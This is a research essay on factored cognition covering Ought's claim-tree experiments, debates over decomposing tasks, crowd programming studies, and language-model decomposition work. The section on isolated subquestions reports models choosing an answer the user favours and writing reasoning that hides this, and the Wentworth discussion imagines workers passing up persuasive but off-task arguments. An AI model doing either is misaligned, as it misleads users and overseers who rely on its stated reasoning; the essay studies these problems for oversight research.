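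Suppose the root claim is that the reviewer found the film too long, and the subclaims are that the final hour bored the reviewer and that the reviewer would have cut a subplot. The quote "by the third wedding I was counting ceiling tiles" supports the first subclaim, and the quote "the last dance is worth the wait" rebuts it. Two judges assess parts of this argument without seeing the review itself. One sees only the first subclaim and its two quotes, and estimates how likely the subclaim is to be true. The other sees the root claim, the subclaims and any rebuttal to the step from the subclaims to the root claim, and estimates how likely the root claim would be if the subclaims were true.

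Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, which showed how well they could guess without evidence. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals. Depth 2 added the layer of subclaims, and judges who assessed the root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, though some of that text was a standard template.

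Ought accepted a root claim only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid, so one weak step was enough to reject it. The rationale is that if each step makes its conclusion certain, true evidence and sound steps cannot lead to a false conclusion, so an argument for a false claim must contain an error. A judge who finds the bad step doesn't need to know how the rest of the argument works. When quotes only make a claim likely, however, every judge can be reasonable and the claim can still be false.

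### Combining the judges' answers

At least four people assessed each step, each giving a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers and compared it with a threshold. Suppose four judges answer 20, 50, 60 and 90 per cent. The 50th percentile, or median, is 55. The 25th percentile is 42.5, three quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the next, and the 1st percentile is 20.9. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the step passes at the median but fails at the 25th percentile. A low percentile therefore gives sceptical judges more influence.

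Ought built 51 trees and obtained enough judgments for 49, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. These 49 trees received 2,722 judgments. At depth 2, they had 207 steps in total, just over four per tree, and received 1,552 of the judgments. At depth 0, the median answer was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When judges had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, so they evidently could not answer from general knowledge.

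For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Recall is the share of true claims that the process accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Ought cared most about precision because its priority was to avoid accepting false claims.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
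| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

At depth 2, the process classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (69 per cent), accepting 10 true claims and rejecting 24 false ones. Rejecting every claim unread would have been correct for 25 of the 49 (51 per cent). Ten of the 11 accepted claims were true, but the process rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

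Ought said that it restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51, the full dataset. They include one true claim and one false claim that are missing from the depth-2 counts. Without these two, depth 1 would have between 31 and 33 correct answers out of 49, compared with 34 at depth 2, so adding subclaims gained between one and three correct answers. Some of the judges at depth 2 also had more text to read. Ought concluded that the results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly.

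### Why the scores are fragile

The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the judges' answers. Each tree received about 32 judgments on average, so a single answer well below 23 per cent was usually enough to reject it. Ought had expected that combining judgments would smooth out occasional mistakes, but judges gave widely varying answers to the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging would have preserved this bias, so the most sceptical judge was more useful than the typical one.

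The effect of a veto also depends on the number of judges, because each additional judge is another chance for a sound step to fail. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more. With 20 judges per step, the same setting would reject many more true claims.

The scores at depth 2 fall considerably under other settings. The counts in the last three rows below follow from Ought's published rates.

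| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% | 91% | 42% |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% | 60% | 25% |

Someone who picked 11 of the 49 claims at random would get at least ten true ones only about once in 565 tries. Ought chose its best setting after seeing the answers, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that the judges could tell true claims from false ones. With whole-number percentiles and thresholds from 1 to 100, there are 10,000 combinations, and some will do well by luck. At the more ordinary setting of the 25th percentile and a 50 per cent threshold, the process accepted 20 claims, of which 12 were true. Random picking would do at least that well about one time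 in six.

The depth-0 results show that a fitted score can be misleading. Those judges had no evidence, yet Ought found a setting with 100 per cent precision, because the process accepted just two claims and both happened to be true. Precision at depth 2 is based on only 11 accepted claims. Accepting two more false claims would have reduced it from 91 to 77 per cent, below Ought's minimum.

Medical researchers have measured the same problem in screening tests. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, repeatedly drew samples from data on 44,503 people and chose the cutoff score that worked best in each. This exaggerated the test's accuracy, and inflated its recall more in smaller samples. They also describe an earlier study of another depression questionnaire, in which the same practice overstated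 recall by 7 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1 point in samples of 1,000. Ought had only 49 trees and fitted two settings instead of one, so its overstatement could well be larger. It could have fitted the settings on half the trees and tested them on the other half, although that would have left only 24 or 25 trees for the test. Ought had set a threshold in advance from earlier work, but the experiment had changed too much for it to be useful.

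There is still some sign that the judges could find bad steps. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 per cent, compared with one for true claims. Such a step was therefore a good reason to distrust a claim, but the other 16 false claims had none, so judges could not safely accept a claim just because it lacked one. This cutoff, too, was chosen after looking at the finished data.

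Longer arguments would make the one-weak-step rule harder to satisfy. If steps pass or fail independently, a recall of 42 per cent with about four steps per tree means that each step of a true claim's tree passes about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about 12 per cent of true claims would survive ten steps. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually work reliably. Such a tree would have 121 steps if every claim had three subclaims. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but each would have to pass more than 99 per cent of the time just to keep recall at 42 per cent.

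### Context that no short quote carries

Ought also examined the trees that came out wrong at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted 12 true claims the process rejected and nine false ones it accepted, one more than the published rates imply.

Some false claims had a supporting quote that was misleading only because the rest of the review was missing. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the whole review, Ought described the problem as

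P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Someone who reads only the quote should think the claim is more likely true than not, while someone who reads the whole review should think it very unlikely. A judge who sees only the quote and answers 60 per cent has therefore made no mistake, so asking more judges doesn't help.

The second expert could try to supply that context in a rebuttal, but had only 200 characters. Sometimes a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases, the correcting evidence was spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short extract conveyed it.

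Lowering a probability from 0.6 to 0.1 changes the odds from 3:2 in favour to 9:1 against, a factor of 13.5. Suppose that 20 independent hints of 100 characters each contribute equally to this change. Each hint then reduces the odds by a factor of only about 1.14. The rebuttal has room for two hints, and after reading them the judge should still consider the claim 54 per cent likely. All 20 hints would take 2,000 characters, ten times the limit.

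One false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The film is *The East*, a 2013 thriller about an anarchist group, and the reviewer uses "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults. Various details in the review suggest that the activists are adults, such as one member having a degree, but Ought found them hard to condense into a short quote. However, the review's description of one member as a Stanford-trained former aid worker easily fits into 200 characters, although a judge might take him for the only adult in a group of teenagers.

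An expert limited to short quotes can also have trouble supporting a true claim. Ought quoted a paragraph of about 750 characters from a review of *I Don't Feel at Home in This World Anymore*, in which the heroine meets a racist, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence shows much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. This is more an illustration than a proof, since the reviewer later says that the film is worth seeing, and the expert could quote that.

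A judge may need only a very short conclusion from a long piece of evidence. "The activists are adults" would have corrected the mistake about *The East* in four words. But the judges could not trust such a sentence on its own, because a dishonest expert could as easily write that the activists are teenagers. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals to be claims with their own supporting quotes and counter-rebuttals, so that judges could check them. This would make rebuttals easier to interpret but enlarge the tree.

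Suppose a laboratory asks an isolated agent to check whether a new training method works. The agent sees that a model trained with the new method scored two points higher than one trained with the old. The experiment logs contain many small reasons for doubt: the old method's model was trained on an earlier version of the data, one run restarted after a crash, and the difference shrank in the last few tests. To weigh these, the agent might need most of the logs, which would also reveal much of the method. A trusted agent that has read everything could instead report that the comparison was unfair. That would reveal very little, but the isolated agent would be relying on the report rather than checking the result.

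Developers of automated fact-checkers have encountered similar problems. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the term "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim on its own but stops supporting it once the context or missing conditions are known. It reassesses the evidence against the full claim instead of just one part. The fact-checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses the same one-weak-step rule as Ought's experiment. It checks each claim against separate chunks of the source text, then against the whole text, using the first result only as a hint. Both methods restore some of the context that splitting removed. For a fact-checker this takes only more computation, but a secretive laboratory would also have to disclose more.

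More text may not be enough if it doesn't match the piece being judged. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into subclaims raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by about 0.06 on one fact-checking dataset when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When every subclaim came with the same evidence, for the original claim as a whole, the score barely changed.

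### Missing evidence and badly written trees

Ought found problems other than scattered context in most of the nine false positives. In eight, judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. Ought also listed eight trees in which individual steps were too complex, and seven trees had both problems.

One such tree concerned a review of Zhang Yimou's film *To Live*. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, though together they seem to support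 the root claim. According to Ought, the reviewer instead wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history.

The judges could have noticed this gap without the review, because they had all the subclaims and only had to decide whether the root claim would follow if those were true. The second expert could not point out the problem, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no passage in the review describes what an argument about it has left out. One sentence of explanation would probably have been enough. Ought suggested allowing such explanations, training the judges better and dividing the argument into smaller steps.

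The experts who built the trees also made clear mistakes, such as choosing weak quotes, writing vague claims, or making a subclaim more specific than the review supported. These mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 false negatives. One careless subclaim is enough to get a true conclusion rejected. A second person could catch many of these mistakes before the judges see the tree, without giving the judges more context.

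The answers treated as correct were not always certain, because they depended on the opinion of the expert who had written the claim. In eight of the 21 errors, Ought thought the root claim might not have been clearly true or false. The judges may have been right in some of these cases.

Ought's list of causes contains few clear cases where context was the problem. Ought listed ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause of three of the nine false positives, but all three also had a poorly chosen rebuttal or a root claim that was not clearly false. Evidence that was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree contributed to six of the false negatives, but it was the only listed cause in just one of them. The experiment therefore shows how scattered context can lead an isolated judge to the wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

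The choice of claims makes that frequency even harder to estimate. Employees of Ought who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments, under instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The claims also stayed close to the content of the reviews. Claims that require more inference might depend on scattered context much more often.

The judges were also not fully isolated. Many assessed several steps of the same tree, so they could remember context that the current step did not show. Ought avoided such assignments when it could, and excluded judgments when participants reported that they had seen too much. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai considered the results not very conclusive.

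The study had no comparison group of judges who read the whole review before assessing the same steps. Such a group would have helped to separate the causes. If those judges had rejected the claim about high-school activists but still accepted the one about *To Live*, the first error would have come from missing context and the second from the difficulty of the step. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

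## Disputes over what the human experiments showed

Ought stopped its experiments with people before establishing whether isolated workers can solve hard problems together, and AI safety researchers have since disagreed about what the results mean. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, argued that the idea was hopeless and that anyone with experience of real companies could have predicted the failures. He described his argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of intuitions. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had also expected the relay experiment to go badly but did not consider this strong evidence against the idea.

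### Wentworth's premises

The first premise is that there are few good places to divide a problem. Dividing it cleanly requires an interface, a boundary across which little information has to pass. Wentworth argued that people rarely find new interfaces, and that anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money. If this is right, much of the work is finding where to divide the problem, and whoever does that has to understand the whole problem.

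An engineer who joined the discussion gave an example from designing laser equipment. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once someone realised the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

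Another commenter replied that companies plainly achieve more than individuals by dividing work. Among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, nearly all that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success often leads companies to hire, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. In any case, the employees of these companies were not isolated from one another's work.

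Wentworth's second premise is that shared goals do not remove the difficulty. Wei Dai objected that copies of one AI model would not have the conflicting interests of real employees, which economists treat as the main source of waste in organisations. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people had coordination problems even when everyone wanted the company to succeed.

One participant supported this with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. Nobody had been dishonest, but the housemates could not tell how much an outing mattered to someone else, and the price gave them a quick way to find out.

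Wei Dai answered that slow, detailed communication may not matter if labour is almost free. This is a good reply when the only problem is how much has to be explained, but it is less convincing when a bandwidth limit keeps the explanation from reaching a worker, or when the worker does not know there is something to ask about.

Wentworth also argued that results suffer when one person has the expertise and another knows what the work is for. For example, a business owner and a lawyer will usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. One commenter attributed this to slow communication between human brains, and doubted that evidence about people applies to advanced AI. AI agents do read faster, but a laboratory that wants to keep its method secret would deliberately limit what it tells them, like an owner who refuses to tell the lawyer what the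 deal is.

Another worry is that in a very large tree, the answers that reach the top could be the most persuasive ones produced anywhere in the tree, whether or not they are true, even if every worker means well. A worker far down might ignore its subquestion and return a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, each worker above might pass it on. When a commenter asked about a science laboratory that could test many of the subquestions by experiment, Wentworth was considerably more optimistic. AI research often allows such tests, since agents can run code and measure the result.

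Wentworth took Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant had told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own account. The participant's description matches the complaints about ten-page notes, but not the chains in which players steadily improved the work they inherited. Wentworth also recalled predicting failure in the summer of 2019, more than six months after the relay ended.

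### Shah's defence

Before anyone played the relay, Shah expected that splitting up the cube puzzle Shlegeris had used to introduce the game would multiply the labour by more than 50. Shlegeris estimated that one person would need five hours, so the split version would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. That is more than five times the total time all the players spent in Ought's relay. Shah thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. Shah would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

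So the optimist and the pessimist both expected roughly what happened, which makes the relay poor evidence for choosing between them.

Shah argued more broadly that small groups with little time were never likely to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah thought that Ought did not expect this either, and that it was looking for a success that could support a case for safe AI rather than running a test whose failure would refute the idea. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to make trees much larger, such as storing people's strategies for reuse or having machine learning do the splitting. Its July 2018 plans support Shah's account, since it intended to put off extensive experiments until it had software that could reuse stored actions. Ought later achieved this reuse for the lambda calculus, but its published experiments on reading questions relied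 on people throughout.

Besides the lack of office politics, Shah named two ways in which AI workers would differ from the people in a bureaucracy:

- Developers can work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each employee.
- The trees could be enormous. If each worker may ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, or roughly 10^30.

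Wentworth accepted the point about protocols but thought anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. Wentworth found the point about size less persuasive, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah conceded that size helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

One reader pointed out that, on Shah's view, the method might work even though nobody could ever demonstrate it with a group of people on a hard textbook exercise, and Shah agreed. Failures by small groups are then weak evidence against factored cognition, but the case for it has to rest on argument or on experiments with machines. A secretive laboratory could use identical workers and a carefully designed protocol, but it would gain nothing from a hypothetical tree of 10^30 workers.

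### Why Ought stopped

Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on Evans's announcement of the claim-tree study, asking whether it was Ought's final update, what had happened to the further experiments it mentioned, and what this implied for the idea. Two years later, nobody had replied there.

Ought's staff had given a partial answer in their *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022. They said that choosing a task for the early experiments (essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts) had been about as hard as choosing a way to split it. When an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. They doubted that the findings would hold for real uses of AI, because the findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". Working on Elicit, a research assistant product,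 gave them a clearer idea of which tasks mattered.

Stuhlmüller called Elicit the natural continuation of the work with human participants, because language models could now do the subtasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reported some of Ought's results with this approach. So Ought neither announced that factored cognition had failed nor claimed that the human experiments had shown it worked. Ought's explanation fits the repeated changes of task and rules in the experiments.

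Stuhlmüller also had a reservation about the examples in Ought's talks, such as breaking a numerical estimate into steps, which were fairly concrete. To solve problems far beyond what one person could manage, people would have to write down general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right. This is close to Wentworth's first premise.

### Evidence from crowd work

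Researchers on crowdsourcing, in which many people online each contribute a little, have also tested splitting work. Their aim, unrelated to AI safety, was to let programmers help with a project without first spending days learning about it. In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues had two separate groups, totaling 14 developers, build part of a drawing program in five-hour sessions. Each developer saw one function or one test at a time and had ten minutes to work on it. The software created each new task automatically. When someone finished a function, for instance, it ran the tests and generated a debugging task for every failure.

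The developers, who worked in two groups, completed 1,008 pieces in 44 hours of work, and each kind of piece typically took less than five minutes. They wrote 490 lines of code and 2,920 lines of tests. Neither group finished, and the researchers had to change or add 13 lines for one group and 102 for the other to make the code pass a separate set of tests.

Missing context caused some of the waste. One developer listed the cases to test while another wrote the function from the same short description, and they sometimes understood it differently. The people listing cases could not see the code, so they asked for redundant tests that others had to write. The developers also spent 37 per cent of their working time reviewing each other's contributions. Still, the tests could point a newcomer to the function that needed fixing, which would have helped with the one-line bug in the relay.

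Ought's experiments had no comparison group, which makes a second study especially useful. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, by Aghayi and LaToza, randomly assigned 28 developers to work alone or in one of two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to work on the same online-shopping service, which the researchers checked for 39 behaviours. Those working alone could see the whole codebase of 2,035 lines, while crowd members saw only the function they were working on.

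| Average result | One developer alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours working, of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Behaviours working per person | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Code quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Minutes until a person's first finished task | 164 | 44 |

Splitting the work lowered each person's productivity by a factor of only about 1.3, whereas Ought's question trees took 6 to 24 times as long. The difference in code quality was not statistically significant. The crowd started faster partly because its tasks were smaller. Its first pieces averaged seven lines, compared with 51 for first tasks done alone.

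Seeing less of the code even saved crowd members some time. Both groups could use a simple set of commands for storing data. The developers working alone could also see the code behind the commands, and they spent time needlessly reading about the underlying system. Crowd members could see only what each command did, and did not lose time this way.

Splitting probably adds more work than the factor of 1.3 suggests. The people working alone had to install software and learn the code, which they would do only once in a longer project. The crowd also received each function's name and inputs ready-made. Aghayi and LaToza did not count the time spent preparing the pieces, but they describe an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks on analysis and design before six crowd workers built a web application in four weeks. If everyone worked full time, that is four person-weeks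 of preparation for 24 of crowd work, though the preparation includes design that any project would need.

This preparation is the main difference from Ought's experiments. In crowd work, someone who sees the whole project usually makes the important divisions in advance. LaToza and colleagues gave their developers four functions with descriptions and data formats, and left requirements, architecture and interface design out of the study. Participants in Ought's question trees had to decide how to divide the questions themselves, often without having read the passage. The crowd developers did some splitting too, adding 14 of the 22 functions in the two drawing programs. Apparently, people with little context can split work into smaller pieces once a well-informed person has made the main divisions.

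Dividing the work in advance has its own weakness, because the right division can change as the work proceeds. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. According to LaToza and colleagues, a fixed list of tasks cannot work for programming because nobody can tell from the requirements alone that a particular function will fail a particular test when neither has been written yet. Their software instead creates tasks as the code develops, but it could not determine that the drawing program needed a different set of functions. In research, a surprising result often calls for that kind of change, so the person dividing the work would have to keep revising the division.

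The crowd studies also say little about secrecy. The developers knew what they were building and could ask each other questions.

### Where the two sides agree

Wentworth accepted that some problems split well, giving production lines and competitive markets as examples, but objected that aligning AI by this method requires splitting every subproblem that comes up. A single subproblem that people cannot split could therefore ruin the whole attempt. A secretive laboratory has it easier because it can give such a subproblem to a trusted agent.

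Neither Wentworth nor Shah expected strangers with ten-minute turns to solve hard problems. Shah suspected that the relay players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol beforehand. Wentworth accepted that protocols would be easier to set up for copies of an AI model than for people.

Shah and Wentworth also agree that a small team can do better than one person. Shah expected a group of copies of Shah to do much better than one, given time to practise. Wentworth expected the same of a small team of Wentworths, and imagined larger numbers forming many small teams that worked together in person. People in such teams regularly discuss what they are trying to achieve. Neither cited evidence that a team would do as well if its members could not tell each other what the project was for.

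## Language models as the workers, 2021–2023

By 2021, language models could read and reason well enough to do the small pieces of work that Ought had given to people. The experiments from 2021 to 2023 are dated because their models were far weaker than today's, but they include comparisons that Ought never made with people.

Models can complete many pieces of work quickly. One of Ought's trees was still unfinished after more than two months, whereas a program can call a model thousands of times in a single run. Models are also easier to isolate. Unlike Ought's judges, a model retains nothing from earlier pieces and starts each call with only its training and the text it receives, so an experimenter can give the same model the same piece with and without the surrounding context.

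As with the lambda calculus, tasks with a known procedure were the easiest to split. EleutherAI, an open research group, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to evaluate expressions with several nested operations. On the simplest ones, GPT-3 was right 15 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 66 per cent when it wrote out each step, but all the steps shared one context. A second test used separate calls to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. Accuracy on the simplest rose from 3 to 22 per cent, though every call could see all the definitions. Worked steps made little difference on word problems, where GPT-3 had to work out which calculations to do. It scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent with or without them, and guessing would score 20 per cent.

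### Summarising books from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up the task of summarising whole novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary of the book was left. An average book had about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The model combined the passage summaries into about 20 second-level summaries, then a few longer ones, then the final one. A simple program cut the text by length, so nobody had to decide how to divide the task.

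The OpenAI team wanted people to be able to supervise the work without reading the books. Reading a book took over 12 hours, and reading it and writing a summary together took more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

A passage from the middle of a novel can make little sense by itself, so each worker also received as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as would fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. A 600-token passage and a new summary of up to 128 tokens left room for at least ten earlier summaries. A worker summarising passage 150 would know roughly what had happened since passage 140, but might know nothing about the opening chapters. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying earlier passages in full, but this worked less well because the passages took up too much space.

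For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored a 6 about 5 per cent of the time and a 5 about 15 per cent of the time. The average human-written summary scored about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), and most of the model's summaries were much worse.

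The ratings for whole books were also well below those for the individual pieces. Raters had judged each piece only against the text its worker received, so a worker could get a high rating for accurately summarising an earlier worker's mistake.

Many of the final summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal, an error that one more sentence of context would have prevented.

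Other losses are harder to prevent, as with the scattered evidence in the film reviews that Ought used. A novel may show growing resentment through dozens of small details, none important enough for a chapter summary. Each worker leaves out its own detail, so the final summary misses the theme. In a mystery, a detail may become important only 100 pages later. Non-fiction was easier to summarise. All six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest ratings, perhaps because their authors state the main points more directly.

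*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of having GPT-4 summarise 100 new books. One method merged separate summaries, much as Wu and colleagues had done. The other went through the book in order and kept updating a single summary, so that each worker knew more of the story so far. Four proofreaders marked 840 confusing places in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones, although they usually found the running summaries more detailed. Chang and colleagues suggested that updating is harder because the worker has to decide what to add, drop and rearrange.

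Summaries were more coherent with fewer handoffs. When Anthropic's Claude 2 kept a running summary and read 2,048 tokens at a time, an automated check found no problem in 78.6 per cent of the summary's sentences. This rose to 90.9 per cent when it read 88,000 tokens at a time, which reduced the number of chunks in a book of average length from about 93 to three. These scores measure only whether a summary makes sense, since neither the proofreaders nor the automated check compared it with the book.

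Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, let the workers who merged summaries also see extracts from the original text. In the one book they checked by hand, the share of correct claims was 59.1 per cent with summaries alone, 72.7 per cent with summaries and extracts, and 48.8 per cent with extracts alone. The extracts contained accurate details but gave a poor overview of the plot. Across 194 books, giving workers both summaries and extracts raised an automatic score for agreement with expert summaries only from 42.2 to 45.6.

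### Answering subquestions in isolation

None of the book studies compared isolated workers with workers who could see the whole task. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, did so with an Anthropic model closely related to Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

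- **Step by step:** it wrote out its reasoning and then chose an answer.
- **Subquestions in one context:** it asked itself when each band had formed, answered both subquestions, and then chose.
- **Isolated subquestions:** it wrote the subquestions, but a separate call answered each one without seeing the original question. The replies went back to the model, which could ask more before choosing.

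The researchers also tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. A model may choose an option because the user seems to favour it, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the user. In one test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
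|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

This design separates the effect of splitting from the effect of isolation. Splitting alone lowered accuracy by 0.4 points (about five questions in 1,200), which could easily be chance. Isolation lowered it by another 3.8 points (about 46 questions), with drops on all four sets of questions. The model scored 79.7 per cent when it saw example questions with answers but wrote out no reasoning, so isolated subquestions kept only about a third of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning.

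Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. When it got no useful reply, it sometimes repeated the question instead of adding the missing context. The researchers had put examples in the model's instructions to discourage this. They did not count how often it happened, so it remains unknown how much isolation would hurt performance if the subquestions were well written.

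These questions also make isolation look easier than it would be in most research, because a worker who doesn't know when The Shins formed would not be helped by learning about Paramore. Correct replies do not guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models got about 40 per cent of questions wrong despite answering every subquestion correctly.

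Faithfulness improved because workers never see which answer the user prefers. A worker looking up a band's founding date, for example, cannot adjust the date to match that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the written steps. Isolation blocks this shortcut for the workers, but the model that makes the final choice still sees the original question, which probably explains why a wrong suggestion still caused a 9.2-point drop.

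Other evidence on faithfulness was less favourable. The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the flawed arguments should almost certainly have led to a different answer, but only a third did, even with isolated subquestions. In a separate test, users described their own opinions before asking a question. With isolated subquestions, the workers agreed with the users less often and so seemed more independent, but apparently only because the subquestions left out the users' opinions.

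Newer models may also have less to gain. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one kind of hint.

More faithful reasoning would help a laboratory with a secret method find out why its agents reached a conclusion. But whoever checked the reasoning would need to read the subquestions and replies together, and would learn much more than any of the workers.

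### Finding and repairing the step that fails

Radhakrishnan and colleagues let the model divide each question as it went along, whereas Reppert and colleagues at Ought had people design the division. They wanted their research assistant, Elicit, to answer questions about scientific papers. The first version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked a model to answer from it. The developers tested it on papers for which they knew the right answers, looked through a record of every call to find the step that had failed, changed that step, and tested again.

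| Question | First version | Best version | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

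Most of the early failures came from giving the model the wrong context. The first version made 64 mistakes about whether participants had followed the treatment. In 51 of them, the model answered that the paper did not mention this, although it did. That answer was correct for the paragraph the model had received. Accuracy rose to 77 per cent when the model received the right paragraphs.

The developers solved the first placebo problem by asking about every paragraph separately and combining the replies. They had also designed a more elaborate method, based on how they read papers themselves, which listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and decided whether any of them received a placebo. The elaborate method added almost nothing. A simple search for words such as "placebo" scored 94 per cent, so the score of 98 per cent is only weak evidence that splitting the task helps. Describing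 the placebo was harder, and the word search scored only 10 per cent on it.

For the questions about experiments, groups and treatment, the developers first improved the choice of paragraphs. They then tried two ways of giving the worker more context. In one, a model inserted background from earlier paragraphs, in square brackets, to make each paragraph self-contained. In the other, the worker saw examples of good answers about other papers.

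| | Better choice of paragraphs | With background inserted | With example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Groups in each trial | 78% | 75% | 86% |
| Following the treatment | 61% | 54% | 70% |

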